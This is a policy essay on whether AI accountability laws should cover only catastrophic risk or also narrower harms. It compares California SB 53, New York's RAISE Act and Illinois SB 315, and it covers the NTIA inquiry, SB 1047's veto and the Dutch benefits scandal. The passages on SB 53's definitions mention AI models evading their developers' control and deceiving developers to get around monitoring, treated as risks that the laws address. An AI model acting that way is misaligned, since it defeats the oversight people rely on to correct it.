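# How far government accountability rules for AI should reach: catastrophic risk only, or narrower harms too

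## What AI accountability rules are and how their scope is set

An AI accountability rule is a legal duty to disclose, test, record, explain or answer for what an AI system does, with consequences for failing to do so. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure, and that almost 150 of them became law. The bills cover subjects as different as faked videos, biased decision software and AI systems that escape human control. People who agree that AI companies should be accountable for some harms still disagree about which harms AI-specific duties should cover. Some would confine these duties to catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm. Others would extend them to discrimination, harm to children, consumer harm and lost jobs, or would put all of these in one framework. Still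 others think existing law can deal with AI and want no AI-specific rules.

### Accountability and its instruments

Accountability is a relationship in which an agent must justify its conduct to a forum, which supervises the agent, questions it and passes judgment. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) takes this definition from Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. It was published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the US president on information policy. With AI, the agent is usually a company, and the forum is a regulator, a court or the buying public. A rule therefore has to settle who answers, to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer is unsatisfactory. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires their developers to report serious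 incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and sets civil penalties for violations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

AI accountability depends on consequences as much as on disclosure. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes a chain in which information about a system is used to evaluate it, and the evaluations lead to consequences such as lawsuits, regulatory action or lost customers. Publishing a model's error rates does not make a company accountable if no regulator, judge or buyer can act on them.

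Six instruments recur in the laws and proposals. One is a disclosure duty, which requires a company to publish information about its system or give that information to an authority. Under SB 53, for instance, a developer releasing a new frontier model must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

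An impact assessment is a company's own written study of whom its system might harm and how to prevent that harm. The company has better access to the system than any outsider, but Goodman notes that firms may judge themselves more leniently. BSA, a software trade association, warned that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results.

In an independent audit, an outside body checks an AI system against stated criteria. The audit may only verify the company's claims, or it may measure the system against a broader standard of safety or fairness. New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools.

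Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong. SB 53 requires them to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against a kind of harm without specifying the steps. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, gave developers of high-risk systems a duty of care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an automated system treats or affects people.

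Finally, liability makes someone pay for harm. Fault-based liability requires the injured person to show that the defendant was careless or worse, while strict liability makes the defendant pay no matter how careful it was.

Lawyers call duties that apply before any harm occurs *ex ante* and those that respond to harm *ex post*. Impact assessments are *ex ante* and liability is *ex post*, while a duty of care is both, since it guides the company beforehand and gives a court a standard to judge it by later. The instruments also depend on one another. Goodman points out that a person whom a biased system has turned down for a job or a loan may never learn that software played a part, let alone prove it. A right to sue does little for that person unless another rule requires the information to be disclosed.

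### The four choices

A rule's scope is the range of harms, actors, systems and stages it covers. Its drafters have to choose which of each to include, and each choice tends to limit the others.

Most debates start with which harms the rules should cover. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the possible harms into six kinds: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. These can overlap. For example, a shop that uses AI to charge customers different prices may invade their privacy by collecting the data, cost them money, and discriminate if the higher prices track race or religion. The list leaves out copyright and the environmental damage from training because it covers only harms from using AI.

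The scope of a rule also depends on which actors it covers. The AI supply chain runs from chip designers through cloud companies, data suppliers, developers and deployers to users. Most accountability rules fall on the developer, which trains or substantially modifies a model, or on the deployer, which puts it to use or offers it to users. Goodman finds good reasons for both. Developers make the early design decisions and know things about the model that nobody downstream can know. Deployers choose the setting, on which much of the harm depends, and they may retrain the model in ways that remove a danger or introduce one. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called SB 53 unusual because it regulates developers, whereas other bills had regulated the businesses using AI. Rules can also narrow their scope by company size. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers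 with annual revenue above $500 million.

Accountability rules can select AI systems by how powerful they are or by what people use them for. SB 53 selects by power. It covers a "frontier model", which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act selects mostly by use. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a company's obligations under the act depend on its system's risk category: the act bans systems with unacceptable risk, sets duties for high-risk systems, requires only transparency for limited-risk systems, and leaves minimal-risk systems alone.

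Which method works better depends on the harm. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that runs on any laptop, can discriminate severely in hiring or lending. A computing threshold would miss it. Computing power is a more sensible proxy for the risk that AI will help someone build weapons, since that worry is about what the most capable models can do, but the proxy may become less accurate over time. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027.

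Finally, a rule's scope depends on whether it applies during training, use inside the company, release, or the years of use that follow. Several organizations that advised the US government in 2023 wanted checks before release. One of them, SaferAI, wanted most risk assessment done before training starts, arguing that training itself can be dangerous. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, in effect argued that early checks are not enough, because a system may behave differently once people use it in a particular setting. SB 53 also applies before release, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they are using internally, by default every three months.

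None of these choices determines a rule's strictness, or how much it demands, which varies independently of scope. A rule requiring companies to obtain a licence before building the most capable models would be narrow and strict. A duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine is broad but light. SB 53 is narrow, and milder than its subject might suggest, because each large developer writes its own safety framework and defines its own risk thresholds, though it must then comply with what it has written. Someone who objects to costly yearly audits of every hiring tool may accept a short notice to every applicant, and so may object to a proposal's strictness while appearing to object to its scope. One proposal to the US government, which its sponsor called "baseline plus", combined light duties for all AI systems with additional duties for riskier ones.

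### What the law counts as catastrophic

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses above $1 billion. Two further conditions narrow this a good deal. The harm must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must be doing one of the following:

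- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute also lets developers exclude risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software that caused harm without a material contribution from the model. New York's amended frontier law uses the same casualty and damage figures and the same single-incident test (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

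The duty to report incidents has a lower threshold than the definition might suggest. Under the text in AGORA, a developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model that causes a single death or bodily injury. Even if no one is harmed, it must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

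Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The statutory threshold is far lower, since fifty-one serious injuries, the scale of a bad train crash, would meet it. The two ideas share some causes, as biological attack and loss of control appear both in SB 53's findings and in most arguments about extinction. But a risk can be existential without meeting the statutory definition. If people gradually handed over so much to AI systems that they could no longer take it back, the loss might be permanent even though no single incident caused it.

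Narrower harms fall outside the catastrophic category and affect particular people or groups, though they can still be serious for those who suffer them. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide may contribute to a death, but only one, and its conduct is not on the statute's list. A lender's software that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants also falls outside the category, because it kills and injures nobody.

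### A hiring tool and a frontier model

Suppose a laboratory trains a frontier model. A software vendor uses it to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a retail chain buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview. The tool turns out to mark down older applicants.

A rule against this would cover the harm of discrimination. It would probably apply to the chain, which makes the decision, and to the vendor, which designed the ranking. The laboratory may not know of either company. The rule would define the system by its use, so replacing the frontier model with a logistic regression would not remove anyone's duty. Tests before the sale might reveal some of the bias, but some would appear only once the chain used the tool on its actual applicants, so an auditor would have to check it again then.

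SB 53 applies to different parts of the same arrangement. It addresses catastrophic harm, so it does not cover harm to the older applicants. It regulates the laboratory, and it covers the underlying model because of the computing power used to develop it, whether or not anyone uses the model for hiring. The laboratory's duties begin before the vendor has bought anything, because a model that can help to make a weapon is dangerous as soon as staff can query it or a thief can copy it.

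So one product may fall under two laws that have almost nothing in common, and each law could work perfectly without addressing the other's problem. Some harms would also fall outside both. If another company built a companion chatbot for teenagers on the same model and the chatbot encouraged self-harm, the hiring rule would not apply, and the frontier law would do little unless the episode met one of its tests. A legislature that wanted to cover the chatbot would have to make the four choices again.

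### How the dispute arose

The argument over scope became public in the spring of 2023. On March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, responded within ten days. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored existing harms, such as worker exploitation, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted a different kind of accountability, including laws requiring companies to document and disclose their training data.

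On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning. Critics pressed an earlier objection harder. They said talk of extinction distracted lawmakers and the press from people AI was already harming, and suited companies that would rather discuss future machines than present products. Defenders of the statement replied that governments can attend to more than one danger at a time.

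The US government opened its own inquiry between the letter and the statement. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), published on April 13, asked what measures could assure outsiders that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". It covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Comments were due by June 12, less than two weeks after the extinction statement.

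NTIA received more than 1,440 comments. By its count, about 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organizations or people writing on their behalf. Industry sent roughly 48 percent of the organizational comments, nonprofit advocates 37 percent and research bodies 15 percent. About 47 percent of the individuals objected that companies were training generative AI on copyrighted work without the owners' consent. This was the most common worry among individuals, but it belonged to neither side of the public debate, and the agency largely left it to the patent and copyright offices.

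According to NTIA's March 2024 report, written principally by Goodman, most commenters accepted that duties should grow with risk but disagreed about nearly everything that would follow from this. The AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, wanted mandatory audits. The US Chamber of Commerce thought voluntary commitments were enough and put the price of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another group called the cost modest compared with that of developing the system. The HR Policy Association, an employers' group, opposed compulsory outside audits of hiring systems because there was not yet an accepted standard for measuring their bias.

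The technology industry was divided over licensing. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licences for the most capable future models, as did the Center for AI Safety in substance. Engine, which represents startups, predicted that licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around the large companies. OpenAI combined licences for a handful of future models with voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before release, which shows how scope and strictness can be traded against each other.

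Organizations also disagreed about who should be held accountable. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wanted regulators to concentrate on the operators of algorithms. Salesforce, which sells general-purpose business tools, said that its customers decide how to use them and know what the people affected have been told. Anthropic warned that holding developers alone responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress. Some doubted that a new framework was needed. The International Center for Law & Economics preferred to examine how AI fits each part of existing law, but the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that companies building or using AI could claim that civil rights and consumer statutes do not cover them.

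Goodman's report recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of "high-risk" models and systems as needed, in some cases before release as well as afterwards. It defined high risk as danger to rights or safety, which a regulator would judge from the setting in which people use a system. A biased hiring tool could qualify as a danger to rights, and a frontier model as a danger to safety. The report also accepted that a model's capability might justify extra scrutiny, but its definition included no casualty figure or computing threshold. The definition was therefore broad, and a company could not be sure in advance whether its system was covered.

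Goodman also conceded that there were too few qualified auditors to check every high-risk system. Some requirements might therefore have to wait, although she expected that a legal requirement would help increase the number of auditors. The recommendations were not binding. Two months later Colorado enacted its law on algorithmic discrimination, and in September 2025 California enacted SB 53, with its threshold of 50 people or a billion dollars in damage.

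## The case for confining the rules to catastrophic risk

People who want to confine AI-specific duties to catastrophic risk usually accept that AI causes other harms. They argue that mass harm requires a kind of rule that biased hiring or a misleading chatbot does not, and that a single law covering all of them would address the most serious harms poorly.

In its modest form, the view is that a law about catastrophic risk should cover nothing else, but legislatures remain free to pass other laws about other harms. SB 53 fits this form, since under the text in AGORA its duties apply in addition to those in other laws. In its strong form, the view is that governments should create almost no special duties for AI except against extreme risks. Hammond (2023) came close to this in *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*. Samuel Hammond, then a senior economist at the Foundation for American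 Innovation, a nonprofit that promotes technological progress, asked the government to reserve licensing and outside safety audits for the most powerful systems, especially ones nobody had yet built. He thought existing law could handle harms from other systems.

### The arguments

Societies usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents. If a lender's software turns out to be biased, a court or regulator can correct it, and the next lender can learn from the case. That method fails if the first accident kills thousands of people. The International AI Safety Report, written by nearly 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" (quoted in *SB 53*, a staff analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Rules made early, on thin evidence, may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence could make it impossible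 to limit the damage. Liability does not solve this problem because, as *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out, making a company pay after a biological attack does not undo the attack.

This is a good reason to act against catastrophes before they happen, if they are likely enough to justify the cost. It is a weaker reason to leave out other harms, because it assumes that someone will notice and correct them. The job applicant in Goodman's report, for example, never learns that software rejected her, so she gets no correction.

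Another argument is that frontier models cost so much that very few companies can build them, so a law that covers only those companies exempts almost everyone else. Hammond cited estimates that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train and GPT-4 over $100 million, and he expected the next doubling in performance to cost 10 to 100 times more. Khan, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, counted roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States in 2026. These companies can afford compliance staff, and several published safety frameworks before any law required them.

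The argument holds only if the danger keeps coming from the developers that spend the most. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, challenged that assumption in their letter on SB 53. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a highly capable model with fewer resources, and objected that the bill's revenue threshold would exempt developers like it. Hammond himself expected computing thresholds to stop working as training became cheaper, but he defended them as a tool for about five years, which he thought would be decisive.

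Regulators' limited expertise is another reason to keep the list of harms short. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI, which Khan reproduces and criticizes provision by provision. In it, OpenAI advises the government to build up technical staff first and add responsibilities gradually. Khan agrees that a narrow mandate is easier to administer in principle, because an agency has fewer kinds of risk to evaluate. But the blueprint's short list includes loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of its successors). There is no accepted way to measure either, so the regulator's few subjects would be among the hardest. Broader rules also wouldn't always compete for the same staff, because an agency that polices job discrimination mostly needs lawyers and statisticians, while one that tests a model for help with weapons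 needs biologists and security engineers.

Supporters also argue that a short list of harms can win votes from both parties. Few legislators want to oppose preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism, whereas a bill on algorithmic discrimination revives old disputes about civil rights law. The best evidence comes from Illinois, where SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *IL SB0315* (2026), labels the bill's sponsorship "broadly bipartisan". The record in California is more mixed. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists only Democratic sponsors, and the state Senate passed an early version 37–0 but approved the final text 29–8.

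Narrow scope probably explains only part of this success. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared six state bills on frontier AI. All six focused on catastrophic harm, but the more demanding ones failed and the lighter ones became law. Light duties may therefore help a bill pass more than a short list of harms does. Groups can also support a narrow bill without wanting the rules confined to catastrophic risk. SB 53's backers included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, and the California Federation of Labor Unions, along with AI safety organizations.

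The last argument is that imposing duties on every use of AI would slow companies in developing beneficial ones. Hammond wrote that existing models could already do far more than companies had found uses for, and that closing this gap would bring large benefits to health care and education. He argued that broad rules might even increase the danger, since investors who found it harder to profit from applying today's models would put more money into building stronger ones.

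Hammond also thought that general-purpose AI might reduce some of the unfairness that broad rules are meant to prevent. The US tax agency audited many low-income families, and Black single mothers in particular, partly because its automated system could handle only simple tax returns. A more capable system might also examine the complicated returns of the rich, and might be less likely to start an audit over a small discrepancy. The example is plausible, but Hammond offered it only as a possibility and had no trial to cite. It also supports his opponents' case, because the audit system he described was automated, crude and harmful, and a law restricted to frontier models would not cover it.

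### How a law of this scope works

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law confined to catastrophic risk from frontier models. New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow California's SB 53 closely, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as modeled in large part on the other two. The easiest way to understand all three is to follow a developer through SB 53.

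A company comes under SB 53 when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so its duties begin before it has a product. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less have fewer duties. When they release a frontier model, they have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and a way to contact the company. They must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the clause on civil penalties names only large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties risks no fine under it.

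A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities would become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at each threshold, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy the model), and the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot relax its own rules without disclosing it.

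When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments along with the basic facts, and explain what it did to follow its framework. It can do this in a system card, the long technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. The company may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years. Khan thought similarly worded exceptions in OpenAI's blueprint were broad enough to cover almost anything.

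The public sees less of what happens inside the company. The company confidentially sends the state summaries of the risks from internal use and reports of incidents. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats most of California's law nearly word for word but gives the state more power. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and large developers pay the office's costs. To develop or operate a frontier model in the state, they must also file an ownership statement, renew it every two years, and keep it current. In California, a developer can change the quarterly schedule for its internal risk summaries by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the office must agree to the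 change. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department also has broad authority to make rules. New York's requirements may therefore grow stricter without a new legislative vote, something California's law does not allow.

SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers in Illinois to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Akerman explains that the auditor determines whether a developer is following its own stated protocols, which California and New York have no clear way to verify. The audit would catch a company that promised to test for biological risk and then skipped the test, but it would be less useful against a company whose framework promised little.

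The table below compares the three laws. It draws on the texts of the California and New York laws and, for Illinois, on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
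|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
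| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

For a company that operates nationally, the shortest deadline will matter most. A developer that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little from California's 15-day deadline, although the two periods start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened.

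A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that could owe it. The business groups still called the fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct violations. A large developer would probably worry more about a public lawsuit from the Attorney General than about the fine.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much stricter. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable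 risk. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers would also have hired outside auditors, a new state board would have issued rules, and operators of large computing clusters would have checked whether customers planned to train a covered model. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat offense.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that the bill applied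 strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Wiener replied that the veto meant companies building an extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers, and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. He also rejected the suggestion that the bill was not based on evidence.

Hammond had already given a more direct answer to the objection about setting in his comment to NTIA a year earlier. He argued that rules based purely on use lump simple software together with general-purpose systems, which can develop abilities their makers did not plan, including the ability to deceive. Newsom's criterion suits narrower harms such as biased hiring, but it would do little about a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, because the person asking may be using an ordinary chatbot on a laptop.

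His point about size is harder to dismiss. Defenders of a computing threshold can say only that the largest models are the most likely to become dangerous first, and that legislators can lower the threshold later.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to start again. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that lawmakers consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine. This recommendation helps explain the list of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly committee, each item on the list once required expert knowledge that a frontier model might now supply. The group also stressed transparency, recalling that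 tobacco companies had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. It warned against relying on any single threshold and advised against thresholds based on developer size.

Wiener's SB 53 adopted much of the group's advice on transparency and dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on unreasonably risky releases. As the bill moved through the legislature in 2025, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, reduced the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers, leaving the Department of Technology to recommend changes.

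Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law still selects models by computing power, and it still doesn't consider whether they are used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He had criticized both features a year before, and the revenue threshold arguably made the first one worse. The yearly review of definitions partly addressed his concern about smaller models. But the main change was in what the law demands, which suggests that SB 1047's strictness had been a bigger obstacle than its scope.

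Much the same happened in New York. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's provisions. The final law, which Hochul signed in March 2026, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

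### Who holds the view, and how strict they would be

Supporters of this position agree on which harms to cover but disagree widely about how strict the rules should be. Hammond wanted a threshold set at the amount of computing needed to match GPT-4. Companies that planned to exceed it would have had to disclose their plans and undergo outside audits of their security and of the model's alignment (whether it does what its developers intend). That would have been stricter than SB 53, which requires neither advance notice nor an audit.

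OpenAI's blueprint makes addressing the most severe risks the "primary goal" of a frontier safety law. It names cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement. Under the blueprint, Congress would write the core of the three state laws into federal law and override state rules on the same risks. States could still legislate on other subjects, including electricity, the environment and the protection of young people. The blueprint is closer to the modest form of the position than to Hammond's. Khan observes, however, that it does not say who should deal with privacy, discrimination, fraud or lost jobs.

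The blueprint would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but could not block a model, and a company could release its model if the center missed its deadline. OpenAI supported licensing such models in 2023, so its preferred scope has stayed narrow while its demands have become milder. Khan calls the narrow definition of safety defensible, because it covers the worst outcomes, but also convenient for OpenAI. The harms it omits prompt most AI regulation, and a company selling AI products to the public would bear the continuing cost of complying. A convenient argument can still be correct, but a company's support for narrow rules is weak evidence that they are best.

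Anthropic has moved in the other direction. In 2025 it proposed a transparency framework for only the largest developers, which CSIS ranks among the lightest of the nine laws, bills and proposals it compared. Later that year Anthropic supported SB 53, praising it for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. In its letter, Anthropic said the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did. If so, the law puts little burden on those companies and changes little as long as they keep those practices. Anthropic argued that a legal duty would stop laboratories from cutting back on safety work and disclosure under competitive pressure. By June 2026 it wanted much stronger rules. Its Advanced AI Framework proposed tests modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that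 failed.

Two governments have narrowed the work of their AI testing bodies. In February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its new remit still included crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, which are well below any catastrophic threshold. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also asked the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Neither body is a regulator, so these changes affected what governments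 study and test more than what companies must do. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, the US center had voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, is at the strict end of these proposals. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw such systems, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. This goes further than SB 53, which requires a developer to explain how it would keep a dangerous model under control. The pause would also delay new models meant for ordinary uses, so the bill could restrict more products than many laws on everyday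 harms, even though it is aimed at the most extreme danger.

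## The case for covering narrower harms

Civil rights and consumer groups, unions, children's advocates and many scholars of algorithmic harm want AI rules to cover what companies and governments already do to people with software. Their concerns include applicants rejected by screening tools, families who lose their benefits, teenagers whose chatbots encourage self-harm and workers who lose their jobs to automation. Some think the risk of extinction is a fantasy, while others accept that it is real and object only to laws that cover nothing else.

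Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who has also written on existential risk, takes the more moderate position in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025). Kasirzadeh argues that lawmakers should keep unlikely catastrophes in mind but base their rules on failures they can already observe.

### The arguments

Narrower harms are happening now, so a regulator can measure them. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in 2023, the legal scholar Ryan Calo replied that people should focus on privacy, bias and environmental and social damage, because these "are actually happening". Sætra and Danaher (2023) collect several such replies in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. They also sketch a chart that rates bias as extremely likely but lower in impact, and runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact.

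The chart is only an illustration and can't settle priorities, since a small chance of an enormous loss may matter more than a certain but smaller one. The argument is more persuasive on practical grounds. Kasirzadeh observes that societies may never agree on how likely extinction is, but they can agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits, and an inspector can check whether they do. Engineers also have methods to offer. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers and found that about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy, while very few dealt explicitly with extinction.

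The next argument is that victims, like the rejected applicant in Goodman's report, often can't tell that an algorithm decided against them. Even an applicant who knew would see only her own result. Discrimination shows up when someone compares many people's results, and the company holds those records.

Advocates add that the harm falls on people with little power to resist it. A Connecticut state commission on women, children and equity told legislators that employers increasingly use AI to make decisions in occupations with many women, especially Black and Latina women. Low-paid workers are unlikely to hire a statistician to challenge a score. This is a reason for public enforcement, though the same argument applies to unfair decisions made without software.

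Finally, some critics say that an agenda limited to catastrophic risk suits AI companies. According to Sætra and Danaher, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected its signatories of trying to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. A milder criticism is that a law covering only catastrophic risk from frontier models imposes no duties on companies for most of what they sell, whatever its supporters intended.

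### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) used official documents to reconstruct software's role in a serious government failure. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which administers childcare benefits, adopted a model that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The model used nationality as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants who weren't Dutch nationals. It also had a self-learning component that could change how the model worked without a programmer's instruction. When the model selected a family, the authority suspended the family's benefits and opened an investigation.

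Much of the damage came from how the authority then treated parents. It treated them as fraudsters over a missing signature or a late payment, and demanded that they repay large sums at once. It had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, so it had a reason to seize funds even if an accusation was wrong. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and some lost their jobs or homes. The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021.

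The government is still trying to repair the harm. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) summarizes an investigation of the compensation program by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the finance ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received at least €30,000, for a total of at least €600 million, and the mistake delayed help for actual victims.

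The scandal shows that a fairly simple model can contribute to serious harm on a large scale, and no law on frontier models would have covered it. It is weaker evidence that the Netherlands lacked a rule against what happened, because the country's data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million under existing privacy law, calling its use of data on dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). Even an unbiased model would have sent families into a system that ruined people over small errors. Amnesty itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

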